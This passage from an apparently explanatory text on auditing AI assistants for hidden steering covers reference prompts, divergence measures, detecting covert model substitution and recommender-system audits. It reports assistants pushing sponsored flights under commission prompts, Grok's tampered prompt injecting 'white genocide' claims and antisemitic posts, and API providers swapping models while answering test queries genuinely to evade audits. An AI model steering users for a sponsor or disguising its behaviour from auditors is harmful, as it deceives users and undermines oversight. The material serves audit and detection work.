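Under the commission prompt, the deployed assistant seems to lean 2 points away from S, because both models follow the same instruction. Filling in all four cells takes little work and shows how much the instruction shifts each model, 27 points for one and 15 for the other. Some of that shift may come from the change of wording itself, since almost any edit to a prompt changes the replies a little.

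### Sponsored flights in twelve models

Maier and colleagues included the sponsorship cue in every trial of their travel test. They tested two OpenAI models as well as the ten open ones, with 100 trials each. The share of replies recommending the sponsored flight ranged from 17% for Phi-4-mini to 81% for Qwen3.5-9B, with gpt-3.5-turbo at 61% and gpt-4o at 45%. Without a comparison prompt that omits the cue, we can't tell how much of the gap between Phi and Qwen comes from the cue and how much from differences in which flights the models would recommend anyway.

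Some of their other experiments do change the prompt. Gpt-4o recommended the sponsored flight in 26% of trials when told to serve only the customer, 35% when told to treat customer and company equally, and 47% when told to serve only the company. The 21-point difference between the first and last prompts measures the effect of reversing an instruction rather than removing one.

They also added short requests to the user's message. Across the ten open models, asking the assistant to disregard any instruction to favour sponsored airlines cut the rate of sponsored recommendations from 46.9% to 3.7%. Asking for a neutral comparison table followed by the cheapest acceptable flight cut it to 1.0%. Among 1,000 matched pairs of trials, 465 lost the sponsored recommendation when the user asked for the table, and only 6 gained one. The table request is the weaker reference prompt because it also tells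 the model to choose on price, which counts against the expensive sponsored flight. The request to disregard the instruction comes closer to deleting it, so the drop of 43 points is probably near the instruction's true effect, unless the request also made models avoid sponsored airlines they would otherwise have recommended.

A reference prompt must remove the suspected cause completely. When Maier and colleagues raised the booking site's commission from 1% to 20%, gpt-3.5-turbo's rate of sponsored recommendations changed by at most 7 percentage points. An auditor who used the 1% prompt as the baseline might conclude that commission hardly matters, even though both prompts mention a commission. Raising the user's wealth from $500 to $200,000 increased the rate by 78 to 80 points, so the two prompts must also be tested with the same mix of users.

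The estimated effect can depend on the scorer even when the same scorer rates both arms. Three judge models scored the same replies from the open models and gave sponsored-recommendation rates of 47%, 65% and 71%. The comparison-table request lowered the rate to between 1% and 2% under every judge, so the estimated reduction ranges from 46 to 69 percentage points.

### Distance from GPT-4.1 at every turn

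Dongre and colleagues studied whether models lose track of their instructions as a conversation grows. At each turn t, they measured the tested model's KL divergence from GPT-4.1, written Dₜ. GPT-4.1 stands in for a model that keeps to the original goal. In one task, the tested model had to rewrite text as three bullet points in a formal academic tone, within a word limit, while later messages asked for a conversational style or a personal anecdote. The other task came from τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service conversations, in which the tested models played the customers.

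Their model of how the divergence evolves is

Dₜ₊₁ = Dₜ + gₜ(Dₜ) + ηₜ − δₜ

where g is systematic drift, η is random noise, and δ is the effect of a reminder that restates the goal. If g lowers the divergence when it is high and raises it when it is low, D settles around an equilibrium, the level at which the expected change is zero. To find that level, they fit a straight line to the changes:

Dₜ₊₁ − Dₜ = a + bDₜ + noise

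They interpret a negative slope b as a restoring force, and the line puts the equilibrium at −a/b. For the rewriting task they report these values:

| Model | Reminders | Slope b | Equilibrium level |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | No | −0.96 | 1.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | Yes | −1.25 | 0.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | No | −1.05 | 14.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Yes | −1.01 | 15.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | No | −1.43 | 20.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Yes | −2.44 | 17.6 |

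Dongre and colleagues conclude that drift levels off and that reminders lower the level it reaches. The divergence did stay within a band over the eight turns of the rewriting task, but it is much less clear whether that band measures drift.

Llama could have a divergence of 15 from GPT-4.1 without having drifted. The two models come from different companies and would word the same obedient summary differently on the first turn. A constant gap from the first turn reflects a difference between the models, whereas drift would be a change in the gap since then. The gap also depends on how it is calculated. If the divergence is summed over the whole reply, longer replies tend to score higher, and in one published example the 8B model wrote 170 words where GPT-4.1 wrote 120. The models also split text into different tokens, so their next-token probabilities can't be compared directly without a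 rule for matching tokens. Elsewhere in the paper, the 8B model's divergence is 0.42 in a table of reminder effects and 5.8 in the τ-bench results.

The negative slopes are weak evidence of a restoring force, because pure noise produces them too. Suppose Dₜ = μ + εₜ, where μ is the fixed average divergence and εₜ is noise with variance σ², independent across turns. An unusually high value tends to be followed by a fall, because the next value is likely to be closer to μ. The change, εₜ₊₁ − εₜ, has covariance −σ² with Dₜ, and Dₜ has variance σ², so the slope is −1. The "equilibrium" −a/b is the average μ, and the line explains half of the variance in the changes.

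Three of the six reported slopes are within 0.05 of −1, and in two of those three fits the line explains 49% of the variance. The steepest slope, −2.44, would imply an unstable system in which each deviation changes sign and grows by 44% at the next turn, but it is more likely a result of the small sample. The paper's rank correlations are all values that seven data points can produce, and a single series of eight turns would give seven points. With so few points, none of the six slopes is clearly different from −1. The better evidence against runaway drift is that the divergence didn't climb from turn to turn, and the regression adds little to it.

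The paper reports three inconsistent figures for GPT-4.1's divergence from itself: below 0.05 over ten turns in the text, about 0.7 on average in a graph, and 1.8 without reminders in the regression. A model compared with itself on the same history should score exactly zero, so anything above that is measurement error. An error of 1.8 is too small to explain a gap of 15, but it is larger than the 0.9-point rise in the 70B model's level when it got reminders. That rise contradicts the paper's claim of a consistent downward shift, though it may be only noise.

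The evidence on reminders is stronger in the customer-service task. Average divergence fell by 6% to 12% in the three models tested, a drop of 0.4 to 0.8 from a starting level of about 6 or 7. Average scores from a separate judge model, which rated how well replies fitted the customer's profile, goal and context on a five-point scale, rose from 2.7–2.9 to 3.3–3.4. This part of the study is a prompt comparison, since the same model runs with and without the reminder, so its constant distance from GPT-4.1 is present in both runs and largely cancels out. The small reduction in divergence is what one would expect if most of the gap was a difference between models.

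An auditor measuring drift could avoid the problem by using the tested model as its own reference and restating the original instructions just before the reference reply.

### A signed score from two prompts

Even with a perfect reference model, KL divergence does not indicate the direction of steering. If we group the broadband replies by whether they recommend S, 21% do so under the plain prompt. An assistant that raises this share to 48% and one that lowers it to about 1.4% both have a divergence of 0.18 from that baseline (again with natural logarithms).

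A log-likelihood ratio between two prompts keeps the sign. For a reply y to history h, it is

ℓ(y) = log P(y | h, commission prompt) − log P(y | h, plain prompt)

with the same model supplying both probabilities. The auditor gives the model the text of y under each prompt, adds up the log probabilities of its tokens, and subtracts. A positive value means that the commission prompt makes the reply more likely.

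If only the recommendation mattered, a reply recommending S would score log(0.48/0.21) = +0.83, and any other reply would score log(0.52/0.79) = −0.42. The promoting assistant's replies would average +0.18 and the suppressing assistant's −0.40. Replies from the plain prompt would average −0.16, so the neutral point is −0.16, not zero. Relative to that point, promotion scores +0.34 and suppression −0.24.

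The nearest precedent comes from software for detecting machine-written text. *Once a Response, Always a Response* (2026) scores each token by its log probability under a chat model with a reconstructed prompt, minus its log probability under a base model (one without the extra training that turns it into an assistant) with no prompt. Subtracting removes much of the advantage that fluent, common phrases would have under either model. This comparison changes both the model and the prompt, whereas an auditor of steering should change only the prompt. Using such a difference in log probabilities to measure steering extends the idea and needs its own validation.

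The sign of the score shows which prompt a reply resembles more, but the resemblance can be superficial. If the prompt offering a commission for S also makes the assistant chattier, a chatty recommendation of R may score above zero. Comparing it with a mirrored prompt that offers the commission for R helps, because both prompts then make the assistant chattier.

### Grok's system prompt, before and after

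Outside auditors seldom see a deployed assistant's system prompt, let alone change it. Occasionally a company changes the prompt and the public sees the result. Grok is a chatbot on the social network X, made by Elon Musk's company xAI. In a statement reproduced by VentureBeat, xAI said that someone made an unauthorised change to Grok's prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025. The change "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic". Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in answer to unrelated questions. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* describes Grok doing this when asked about a baseball player's salary, and reports that the behaviour stopped within a few hours.

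This lets us compare replies from before, during and after the change, and if xAI's account is complete, only the prompt changed. The baseline is also unusually easy to agree on, because an ordinary assistant has practically no reason to mention South Africa when someone asks about a baseball salary. A handful of such replies is therefore convincing evidence of steering. The effect of a commission on plan S is harder to detect because many honest replies recommend S too. The record of the incident is incomplete, though, since xAI did not give the wording of the change and someone deleted many of the affected replies.

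After the incident, xAI began publishing Grok's system prompts, and the *New York Times* used them for a proper reference-prompt comparison. According to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*, reporters put 41 political questions to Grok through its API (the interface that lets other software send messages to a model), using prompts xAI had deployed at different times. By 11 July, according to a passage quoted by FlowingData (2025), the updates had moved the answers to more than half of the questions to the right, mostly on government and the economy, and the answers to about a third to the left, mostly on social issues. These shifts would have partly cancelled out in an average over all 41 questions.

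The reporters also tested a version of Grok without these editorial prompts. Its answers were more neutral and resembled those of ChatGPT and Gemini. The Decoder takes this as evidence that the slant came from deliberate editorial choices. The comparison supports the claim that the prompts caused the shift, but the evidence that it was deliberate comes from the wording of the prompts and Musk's public complaints. Resembling ChatGPT and Gemini doesn't establish neutrality, because all three could lean the same way.

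Published prompts may also be incomplete. In July 2025 Grok produced antisemitic posts, and xAI blamed instructions in upstream code that had been active for 16 hours. NDTV quotes the company as saying that this code was independent of the underlying language model. The instructions included a line telling Grok not to be afraid of offending "people who are politically correct". The software developer Simon Willison noticed that this line was missing from the history of published prompts. An auditor who reran every published version would have missed the text that xAI held responsible. Collecting the assistant's replies from the product people use, and using the API only for the baseline, is safer. The difference will then include the effects of anything else the product adds, such as web search or memory.

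### Checking which model answered

The 27-point difference is the effect of the prompt only if the same model answered in both arms. Suppose the auditor runs the plain prompt through a third-party API that serves the other vendor's model without saying so. The baseline would be 35% instead of 21%, and the auditor would report an effect of 13 points. If the API substituted that model for only a tenth of requests, the baseline would be 22.4%, an error of 1.4 points.

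Providers sometimes substitute a different model for the one they advertise. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) audited unofficial resellers of access to well-known models, whose services they found in 187 academic papers. Of 24 endpoints (each a single model at one provider's address), 45.83% failed a fingerprinting test, which compares a model's answers to chosen questions with the known answer patterns of the advertised model. On a medical exam, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 84% through Google's own API and about 37% through the resellers. They caution that failing the test supports the conclusion that a provider swapped the model but doesn't prove it.

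Models served by established providers can differ from the original too. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, collected replies from an API and from a trusted copy of the model, then tested whether replies differed more between the two sets than within each set. In the summer of 2024, 11 of 31 endpoints serving Meta's Llama models differed from the weights Meta had released. Each audit cost less than a dollar. A failed test doesn't necessarily invalidate a measurement of steering, because compressing a model to save money can change its wording without changing which broadband plan it recommends.

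Dishonest providers can make model substitution harder to detect by using a cheaper model for only some requests, or by recognising test questions and answering those with the genuine model. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) examines both tactics. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) responds to them with prompts that look like ordinary traffic. The auditor needs only one API reply per prompt and compares it with many replies from a local copy of the genuine model.

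But honest providers also differ in their sampling settings and default system prompts. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) allows for this by measuring how unlikely each reply is under a local copy of the claimed model, adjusting for any overall shift across the batch, and counting the replies that remain extreme. With 200 requests, the test wrongly flagged ordinary honest endpoints at most 7% of the time. When a provider substituted another model for 10% of requests, the test detected this at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. It did badly when the substitute was the previous release of the same model on the developer's own platform, which it almost never caught on long replies. It also flagged an endpoint that openly adds its own system prompt in 79% of audits with short replies and 99% with long ones, which is useful because a steering auditor needs to know if the supposedly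 plain arm contains an unseen prompt.

A model may also change during the audit. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent the single letter "x" to 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months and tracked the probabilities of each reply's first token. They found 37 suspected changes at 29 endpoints, 34 of them in models with publicly available weights. Two providers replied that they could not share details. Monitoring one endpoint this way costs about 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1's prices, so an auditor can easily do it alongside the main comparison. The method can't distinguish a new model from new hardware, and monitoring an API would miss a prompt change made only in the consumer product.

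The simplest protection against model updates is to alternate requests between the two arms, so that an update affects both. Running all of the deployed arm in March and all of the baseline in April mixes the effect of the prompt with whatever the provider changed in between. When Maier and colleagues repeated the earlier sponsorship test, they measured a rate of 45% for gpt-4o, while the published results implied about 71%. They suspect that OpenAI had updated the model under the same name, though differences in the test setup could also have contributed.

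Chauvin and colleagues' method needs token probabilities, which most APIs don't provide. Only 23% of the 710 working endpoints on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many providers' models, returned any, and those covered only the 5 to 20 most likely tokens at each position. That is enough to detect a change but can be too little to score whole replies. When Mei and colleagues limited their scoring to the top 20 tokens, the chance of detecting a 10% substitution in one set of long replies fell from 69% to 8%, because much of the evidence was in unlikely tokens. An auditor without full probabilities can still sample replies and count recommendations, as the broadband auditor did to get 48% and 21%. Computing the log-likelihood ratio generally requires a model whose weights the auditor can download.

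### When the reference leans the same way

If the reference model shares the assistant's bias, subtracting its results from the assistant's removes that bias from the measurement, as happens when both arms use the same model. For example, if the company behind S has filled the web with flattering reviews, every model trained on them may recommend S more often than the plan deserves.

Models from the same family as the assistant make especially poor references for finding a bias from training. Gao and colleagues estimated the distances between 13 models' outputs and found that models from the same family resembled each other more than models of the same size did. Their test detected every swap between families but missed about a quarter of swaps between some pairs of Llama models. An auditor should therefore choose a reference from another developer, preferably several, though all of them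 may have been trained on the same reviews.

The auditor can swap the names of R and S in the prompt and leave the prices, speeds and guarantees unchanged, which can reveal a bias that changing the model doesn't. If the model keeps recommending S under its new terms, it favours the name, and the auditor doesn't need a second model to show this. This test works only for a bias that the auditor has thought of. For an unknown one, the ideal reference would be a copy of the model trained without the suspected objective, which usually only the developer could make.

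## Separating the assistant's pull from the user's own direction

Sending the same frozen history to two models keeps the user's influence out of the comparison, but in a live conversation the user also steers. For example, someone who arrives half-decided on plan S asks about price guarantees, and even an impartial assistant will then spend most of its replies on S. An auditor who sees the conversation heading towards S needs to know how far the user would have steered it that way anyway.

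Auditors of recommender systems faced this problem first. A person who watches a lot of far-right videos on YouTube may have sought them out or clicked on recommendations in the sidebar, and their watch history looks the same either way.

### Sock puppets and panels

A sock-puppet audit replaces the person with a script that opens the site, plays videos according to a rule, and records what the site recommends. The bots in *From institutional journalism to political extremes* (2026) visited YouTube's French news section before the 2022 presidential election. Their browsers had no cookies or viewing history, so the audit recorded what YouTube offers a first-time visitor.

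In *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos*, Liu, Wu and Resnick (2024) gave each sock puppet an interest in a topic, such as the political right, by having it watch 40 videos. The sock puppet then tried to remove that topic from its recommendations. Watching the videos raised the topic's share of the homepage, though never above half. Clicking "Not interested" worked best, removing 88% of the unwanted recommendations on average.

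Sharma and colleagues distinguish between changing the recommendations to see how the user reacts and changing the user's behaviour to see how the recommendations change. Liu and colleagues did the second, using scripted users. Their experiment measures how a user's behaviour affects YouTube's recommendations, but it can't measure how YouTube affects a user's opinions, because scripted users don't have any.

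Panel studies record what real people watch, often for many months. According to the summary in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2023), these studies find that people's viewing of radical content doesn't increase over time, on average, and that it correlates strongly with what they look at elsewhere on the web. This suggests that the viewing reflects users' own preferences. But the records show only what people clicked on, not what YouTube offered them or what they would have watched without recommendations.

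Neither method can isolate the recommender's effect. Suppose a sock puppet follows every recommendation and ends up watching partisan videos. If the user it imitates would have chosen videos at least as partisan without recommendations, the recommender hasn't made that user's viewing more partisan.

### Four bots with one history

Hosseinmardi and colleagues combined the two methods by giving bots the histories of real people:

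1. They started with the desktop browsing of 87,988 Americans from October 2021 to December 2022. From the people who had watched enough YouTube, they sampled sequences of 120 videos.
2. They chose 125 of these sequences, which they call focal users. In 32 of them the news viewing was almost entirely centrist, and in 93 it was mostly far-right. Far-right histories made up only 1.12% of the full sample, so a random draw would have included hardly any.
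3. For each focal user, four bots logged in to separate accounts and watched the same first 60 videos. YouTube then had the same evidence about all four.
4. The control bot went on to watch the user's other 60 videos. One of the remaining bots always played the "up next" video at the top of the sidebar, another picked at random from the top 30 in the sidebar, and the last picked at random from the top 15 on the homepage.
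5. They repeated the experiment up to three times per focal user, because YouTube gives different recommendations even to identical accounts.

Every video got the partisan score of its channel. The researchers then subtracted:

preference = experience − algorithm

Here "experience" is the partisanship of what the control bot watched, and "algorithm" is the partisanship of what a rule-following bot watched. A positive result means that the user's own path was more partisan than one that followed YouTube's recommendations.

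The result was positive for all three rules, at 0.029 for "up next", 0.016 for the random sidebar and 0.047 for the random homepage. Channel scores have a standard deviation of 0.08, so these gaps are between a fifth and three-fifths of a standard deviation. The gap was small for centrists, and Hosseinmardi and colleagues conclude that recommendations moderated partisan viewing, mostly for the heaviest partisans.

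The three numbers are regression constants, not average gaps. The regression also includes counts of the centrist, right-wing and far-right videos among the first 60, so each constant is the predicted gap for someone who had watched none of those. Each far-right video adds about 0.003 to the "up next" gap, so ten would roughly double it.

A second experiment measured how quickly YouTube's recommendations adjust when a user's viewing changes. Bots watched 30 videos from a far-right history and then switched to a centrist history. Far-right videos disappeared from the sidebar after 30 to 40 more videos, but a few still appeared on the homepage after 90. An auditor could use the same method to test how long an assistant that remembers past conversations keeps catering to a preference the user has dropped.

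### What "following the recommender" leaves out

Real users click selectively. If a sidebar shows 30 videos, three of them far-right, and a user always picks one of those three, the random-sidebar bot would choose a far-right video 10% of the time and the user 100% of the time. The subtraction would attribute the whole difference to preference, even though the user might never have found those videos without the sidebar.

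The control bot's path also reflects recommendations. The people in the panel used YouTube with its recommender on, which had presumably suggested some of their 120 videos. The experiment therefore compares a user plus a recommender with a recommender alone, and no bot shows what the user would have watched without a recommender. If YouTube introduced someone to a far-right channel a year earlier and they now visit it out of habit, those visits count as the user's own preference.

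The bots also compressed months of viewing into two or three days, and they ran in early 2023, after YouTube had changed its algorithm to reduce borderline content. The experiment is good evidence that heavy far-right viewers would have seen less extreme videos if they had followed only YouTube's recommendations. It is weaker evidence that recommendations had little to do with their becoming heavy viewers.

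Results from YouTube may not carry over to other platforms. *Political Biases on X before the 2025 German Federal Election* (2025) found that X's default feed showed more content from the far-right AfD than from any other party. The audit compared each party's share of the feed with its share of the posts that 436 politicians published, and found that both the AfD and the left-wing populist BSW were overrepresented. Users' preferences could account for some of this, because popular posts rise in the feed, but party affiliation also had an influence that the audit could not explain.

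### Preferences that move by themselves

The user's own direction can change during the measurement, because people get bored, grow up and read books, and their tastes shift even when nobody is trying to influence them. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) therefore compares a recommender's effect with "natural preference shifts", the changes that would have happened anyway. Ideally, this baseline would come from a user who could see all available content and choose freely among it. No such user exists, so the paper substitutes a recommender that shows random items.

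In their model, a list of numbers u describes a user's preferences, another list x describes an item, and the product x·u is the value of the item to the user. The gap between a recommender π and the random one is

D = Σₜ E[ xₜ·uₜ(π) − xₜ·uₜ(random) ]

Both terms use the items that the user picked under π. The first scores them by the preferences the user developed under π, and the second by the preferences the same user would have developed under the random recommender. D is large when a recommender has changed people's preferences to favor the things it shows them.

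Carroll and colleagues tested the idea on 1,000 simulated users. The last column below is D, the difference between the two scores they published.

| Recommender trained for | Value by the user's new preferences | Value by preferences under the random recommender | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term engagement | 7.49 | −1.09 | 8.58 |
| Immediate engagement | 5.71 | 2.01 | 3.70 |
| Long-term engagement, with a penalty for shifting preferences | 5.28 | 4.57 | 0.71 |

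The first recommender gets the most engagement of the three, but its users would have disliked what it showed them if their tastes had developed under the random recommender.

Under the random recommender, the simulated users drifted in the opposite direction to the two unpenalised recommenders' push. A before-and-after comparison would therefore understate that push. If users would naturally drift 20 degrees one way, but with a recommender they end up 50 degrees the other way from where they started, the recommender has moved them 70 degrees, not 50.

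These users followed a formula from economics, in a world where the recommender could raise engagement by making people more predictable. The results show that D can detect manipulation that is known to be there, but they don't show that real recommenders manipulate anyone.

Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that a random recommender only approximates having no recommender. A random feed reflects its catalogue, so if two-thirds of the videos on a site are celebrity gossip, about two-thirds of the feed will be too, and some users will acquire a taste for it. Without any feed, they might have searched for something, asked a friend or left the site. An assistant that chose its words at random would produce gibberish, so a more usable baseline for chat randomises only the choice being tested, such as which broadband plan the assistant discusses first, and keeps the rest of the reply competent.

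Many recommenders include some randomness, which a platform can use to separate its own influence from the user's taste. *Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms* (2026) proposes recording, next to each item shown, another item that the algorithm might have shown instead, along with the relative probability of the two. Chance decided which of the two was shown, so the user's taste cannot explain what happened next. As with swapping prompts, the estimate still includes the effects of anything that tends to accompany the feature being studied.

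### Switching a ranked feed on and off

A chronological feed, which shows the newest posts first from the accounts a person follows, is closer to what people had before recommenders than a random feed is. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023) reports an experiment that moved consenting Facebook and Instagram users to a chronological feed during the 2020 US election. These users spent substantially less time on the platforms and saw more political and untrustworthy content, but their political attitudes did not detectably change.

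*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to think that the ranking algorithm may have affected people's politics. In the summer of 2023, the researchers paid X users to spend about seven weeks on a randomly assigned feed, either algorithmic or chronological, and 4,965 completed the study. Before the study, 76% had been using the algorithmic feed and 24% the chronological feed, so the researchers could measure the effect of switching the algorithm on separately from the effect of switching it off.

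Switching it on moved an overall index of political attitudes 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction (95% interval 0.04 to 0.21). Switching it off changed the index by 0.02, which is indistinguishable from zero. Neither change affected which party people identified with or how much they disliked the other side.

Gauthier and colleagues trace part of this asymmetry to the accounts people follow. Users new to the algorithm began following conservative activists, whose posts also appeared in their chronological feeds. The share of posts from conservative accounts in those feeds was 9 percentage points higher than for users who had stayed on the chronological setting throughout. A long-standing algorithm user's chronological feed therefore already contains some of the algorithm's past influence, and an auditor who uses that feed as the baseline leaves this influence out of the measurement.

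The asymmetry could also arise because people who had chosen the chronological feed for themselves react differently. They were older, better educated and more interested in hard news. Reweighting the sample to match on such characteristics didn't remove the asymmetry, but the groups could still differ in ways the survey didn't measure.

An auditor of a chat assistant can make the same mistake by testing long-standing users. If the assistant has spent months recommending S and keeps notes on each user, switching off the commission instruction leaves those notes in place. The user may also have learned to ask about S. A small difference after the switch could therefore mean that the instruction never had much effect or that its effect has lasted. The auditor can avoid this ambiguity by testing new users and switching the instruction on for a random half of them.

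Some audits compare the two feeds within the same account. *The Role of Follow Networks and Twitter's Content Recommender on Partisan Skew* (2025) collected the first 50 tweets from both feeds twice a day, and *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) made a similar comparison with AI agents instead of users. Both feeds start from the same list of followed accounts, so the difference between them isolates what ranking adds to exposure. This comparison does not measure how ranking changes the list itself, which is the mechanism Gauthier and colleagues found.

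The chronological baseline can also change over time. According to the German audit, X's Following feed now ranks posts, though it prioritizes recent ones. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) models the effect of a chronological feed on engagement, which was positive in about a third of the months and negative in the rest.

### When the user moves the assistant

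Unlike a recommender, which responds to clicks, a chat assistant responds to arguments, so the user can change its position during a conversation. In *Beyond One-Way Influence*, Jiang, Caliskan and colleagues (2025) measured how both the users' and the assistant's positions shifted. They recruited 266 Americans and gave each one a contested topic, such as whether schools should encourage parents to track their children by GPS. A control group read a statement opposing their view and could search the web. The others spent at least ten minutes arguing with GPT-4o, which had instructions to take the opposing side. For half of those who argued with GPT-4o, the model also received personal details such as their age, occupation and general opinions.

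Afterwards, the person and the model each rated their agreement with the proposal. The table gives the average size of the change on a five-point scale.

| Group | Change in people | Change in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Statement only | 0.75 | none |
| Standard chatbot | 0.87 | 1.19 |
| Personalised chatbot | 0.93 | 1.48 |

A before-and-after comparison would attribute a 0.87-point change to the standard chatbot. Subtracting the control group's change leaves 0.12 points, with a 95% interval of roughly −0.2 to 0.5. Jiang and colleagues conclude that people's opinions barely shifted while the model moved substantially towards the user.

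However, like KL divergence, these averages ignore direction. A person who moves one point towards the model and a person who moves one point away both count as a change of 1, and so does someone who ticks an adjacent box the second time for no reason.

The paper's other averages let us recover some of the direction. The gap between people and the standard chatbot shrank by 1.75 points, from 3.46 to 1.71. The model moved by 1.19 on average. Even if all of that was towards the user, people must have moved at least the remaining 0.56 towards the side the model had argued for. Jiang and colleagues report almost the same narrowing, 1.77 points, after adjusting for the control group, which suggests that people who only read the statement hardly moved towards it on balance. If so, the conversation shifted people's opinions by half a point or more, and using absolute changes hid the effect. This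 should be checked against the raw data, especially because the paper reports an analysed sample of 259, but its three groups add up to 249.

The model's movement has no proper baseline. The instructions forced it to start from an extreme position, and everyone it talked to pushed back. Some of the 1.19 points may come from the instructions wearing off as the conversation went on. Running the same model with a user who asks neutral questions would show how much.

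### Varying both pulls at once

To separate the two pulls, an auditor can vary both in a two-by-two design. Suppose half of the broadband users lean towards R when they arrive and half lean towards S, and the auditor randomly gives each user an assistant with either the plain prompt or the commission prompt. These are the shares who end up picking S:

| | User leans towards R | User leans towards S |
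|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 10% | 34% |
| Commission prompt | 15% | 53% |

Averaging across each row gives 22% and 34%, the familiar 12 points of steering. But the commission adds only 5 points among users who lean towards R and 19 among users who lean towards S. The interaction is the difference between those two effects:

(53 − 34) − (15 − 10) = 14 points

The total rise from the top left cell to the bottom right is 43 points. The commission alone accounts for 5 and the user's leaning alone for 24. The other 14 appear only when both are present, so they can't be assigned to either alone. Without this interaction, the commission would add the same amount whichever way the user leaned, and the rise could be divided cleanly between the two. With it, an operator could count the commission first and attribute 38 of the 43 points to users' own leanings, while a critic could count the leanings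 first and blame the commission for 19, and the arithmetic would be right either way.

The interaction also depends on the scale. The commission multiplies the share picking S by 1.5 among users who lean towards R and by 1.56 among those who lean towards S, so there is hardly any interaction on a ratio scale. Publishing all four cells lets readers use either scale.

With real people, the auditor can randomise the rows of this table but not the columns. Users who lean towards S may also be richer or more cautious, so the difference between columns isn't due only to their leaning. The auditor can assign leanings at random to simulated users, but the result depends on how well the simulation matches real people.

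In *Model vs. User*, Liscio, Arzberger and colleagues (2026) ran a version of this experiment with one language model as the assistant and another as the user. Each of their ten scenarios set two respectable values against each other. In five, the user had to weigh self-direction against security, for example by deciding whether to leave a stable job for a freer one. The other five set universalism (concern for everyone's welfare) against power. The experiment had seven conditions. In one, neither model was instructed to favour a value. In two, only the user model was. The other four formed a complete two-by-two design in which both models were instructed to favour a value, either the same one or opposing ones.

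Liscio and colleagues scored each reply with a probe, a simple formula that estimates from a model's internal activity how strongly the model is expressing each value. Without instructions, all three assistant models favoured self-direction and universalism. When only the user model pushed towards particular values, the assistant tended to follow. When the two pushed in opposite directions, the average score was on the side the assistant already favoured in 39 of 48 cases. Liscio and colleagues conclude that the assistant's own bias determines which direction prevails.

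The count of 39 doesn't establish this, because it uses the raw score rather than the change from the condition without instructions. Suppose a model scores +0.8 when nobody pushes. If the assistant's instruction and the user then push equally hard in opposite directions, the score stays at +0.8. That would count as a win for whichever side was pushing towards self-direction, even though the score hadn't changed. In four of the 48 cases, activation steering on the assistant had also caused the replies to largely break down into repetitive text.

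The two-by-two shows the two pulls more clearly. The paper reports how far the score drifted between the first reply and the tenth. The table below splits that drift for the self-direction scenarios, using the conditions in which an ordinary system prompt specified which value the assistant should favour. Each effect is the difference between pushing for self-direction and pushing for security.

| Assistant model | Change in the effect of the system prompt | Change in the effect of the user | Interaction |
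|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | −1.71 | +0.41 | +0.33 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.97 | +0.31 | −0.01 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | −1.66 | +0.43 | −0.07 |

As the conversation went on, the system prompt lost influence in all three models and the user gained some. The user's opening message was the same in every condition, so the user model could start to steer the conversation only after the first reply. In the two Llama models, the interaction between the system prompt and the user is close to zero, so their effects add and can be separated.

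With Qwen in the universalism scenarios, the effect of the system prompt grew by 0.36 when the user pushed for power but shrank by 0.12 when the user pushed for universalism, so no single number describes how the prompt's influence changed. The paper gives no standard errors for these averages, so the discrepancy could be noise.

The design also has no condition in which only the assistant has an instruction, so it can measure the effect of reversing the assistant's instruction, but not the effect of adding one while the user stays neutral.

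It is especially hard to keep the assistant the same throughout the test when the system learns from its users. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) studied a campaign on a short-video platform that put promoted content in front of users. The users liked it more than their ordinary behaviour had suggested. The recommender learned this from their reactions and kept adjusting its recommendations after the campaign ended, which reinforced the habits the campaign was meant to weaken. By then, the user's direction and the recommender's were influencing each other. An auditor can prevent this during a test by freezing the model and clearing its memory between conversations. The result then describes the assistant as it was on that day, but measuring the feedback requires a longer trial in which separate groups of users each train their own copy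 of the system.

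## Choosing who plays the user in the alternative conversation

Suppose an auditor reruns the broadband conversation with a baseline assistant, which opens by asking about the user's budget instead of video calls. In the recording, the user replied that they make many calls, which freeze in the evenings. That reply doesn't answer a question about budget, so the auditor needs a different one, but the original user is no longer available to give it.

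The auditor can keep the recorded message anyway, have a user simulator (a language model that plays the user) write a new one, or start again with real people and randomly assign them to assistants. Each choice estimates a different quantity.

| Who plays the user | What the difference between arms includes | Cost | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded messages | Changes in the assistant's replies, given what this user happened to say | A few model calls | The user's words stop fitting the conversation |
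| User simulator | Also the effect of those replies on what a simulated user says and chooses | Model calls for both sides of many conversations | Simulated users don't react as people do |
| Randomised people | The whole effect on the people who took part | Recruitment, payment and ethical review | Paid participants may behave differently from ordinary users |

Replaying the user's recorded messages can't measure an effect on the user's choice. The recording ends with the user picking S, so the user picks S in both arms whatever the assistants do, and the difference is zero. The estimated effect on the assistant's replies can also be too small, because the recorded complaint about frozen calls prompts both assistants to discuss upload speed.

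The other two options let the user respond, so both can estimate τ, the average difference in outcome between the two assistants. In a simulation, the auditor can erase the user's memory and send the same user through both arms, which is impossible with a person. But the resulting average is over simulated users. The simulator's bias is the difference between that average and the average over people, and measuring it requires data from people.

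### Simulated customers are too easy to deal with

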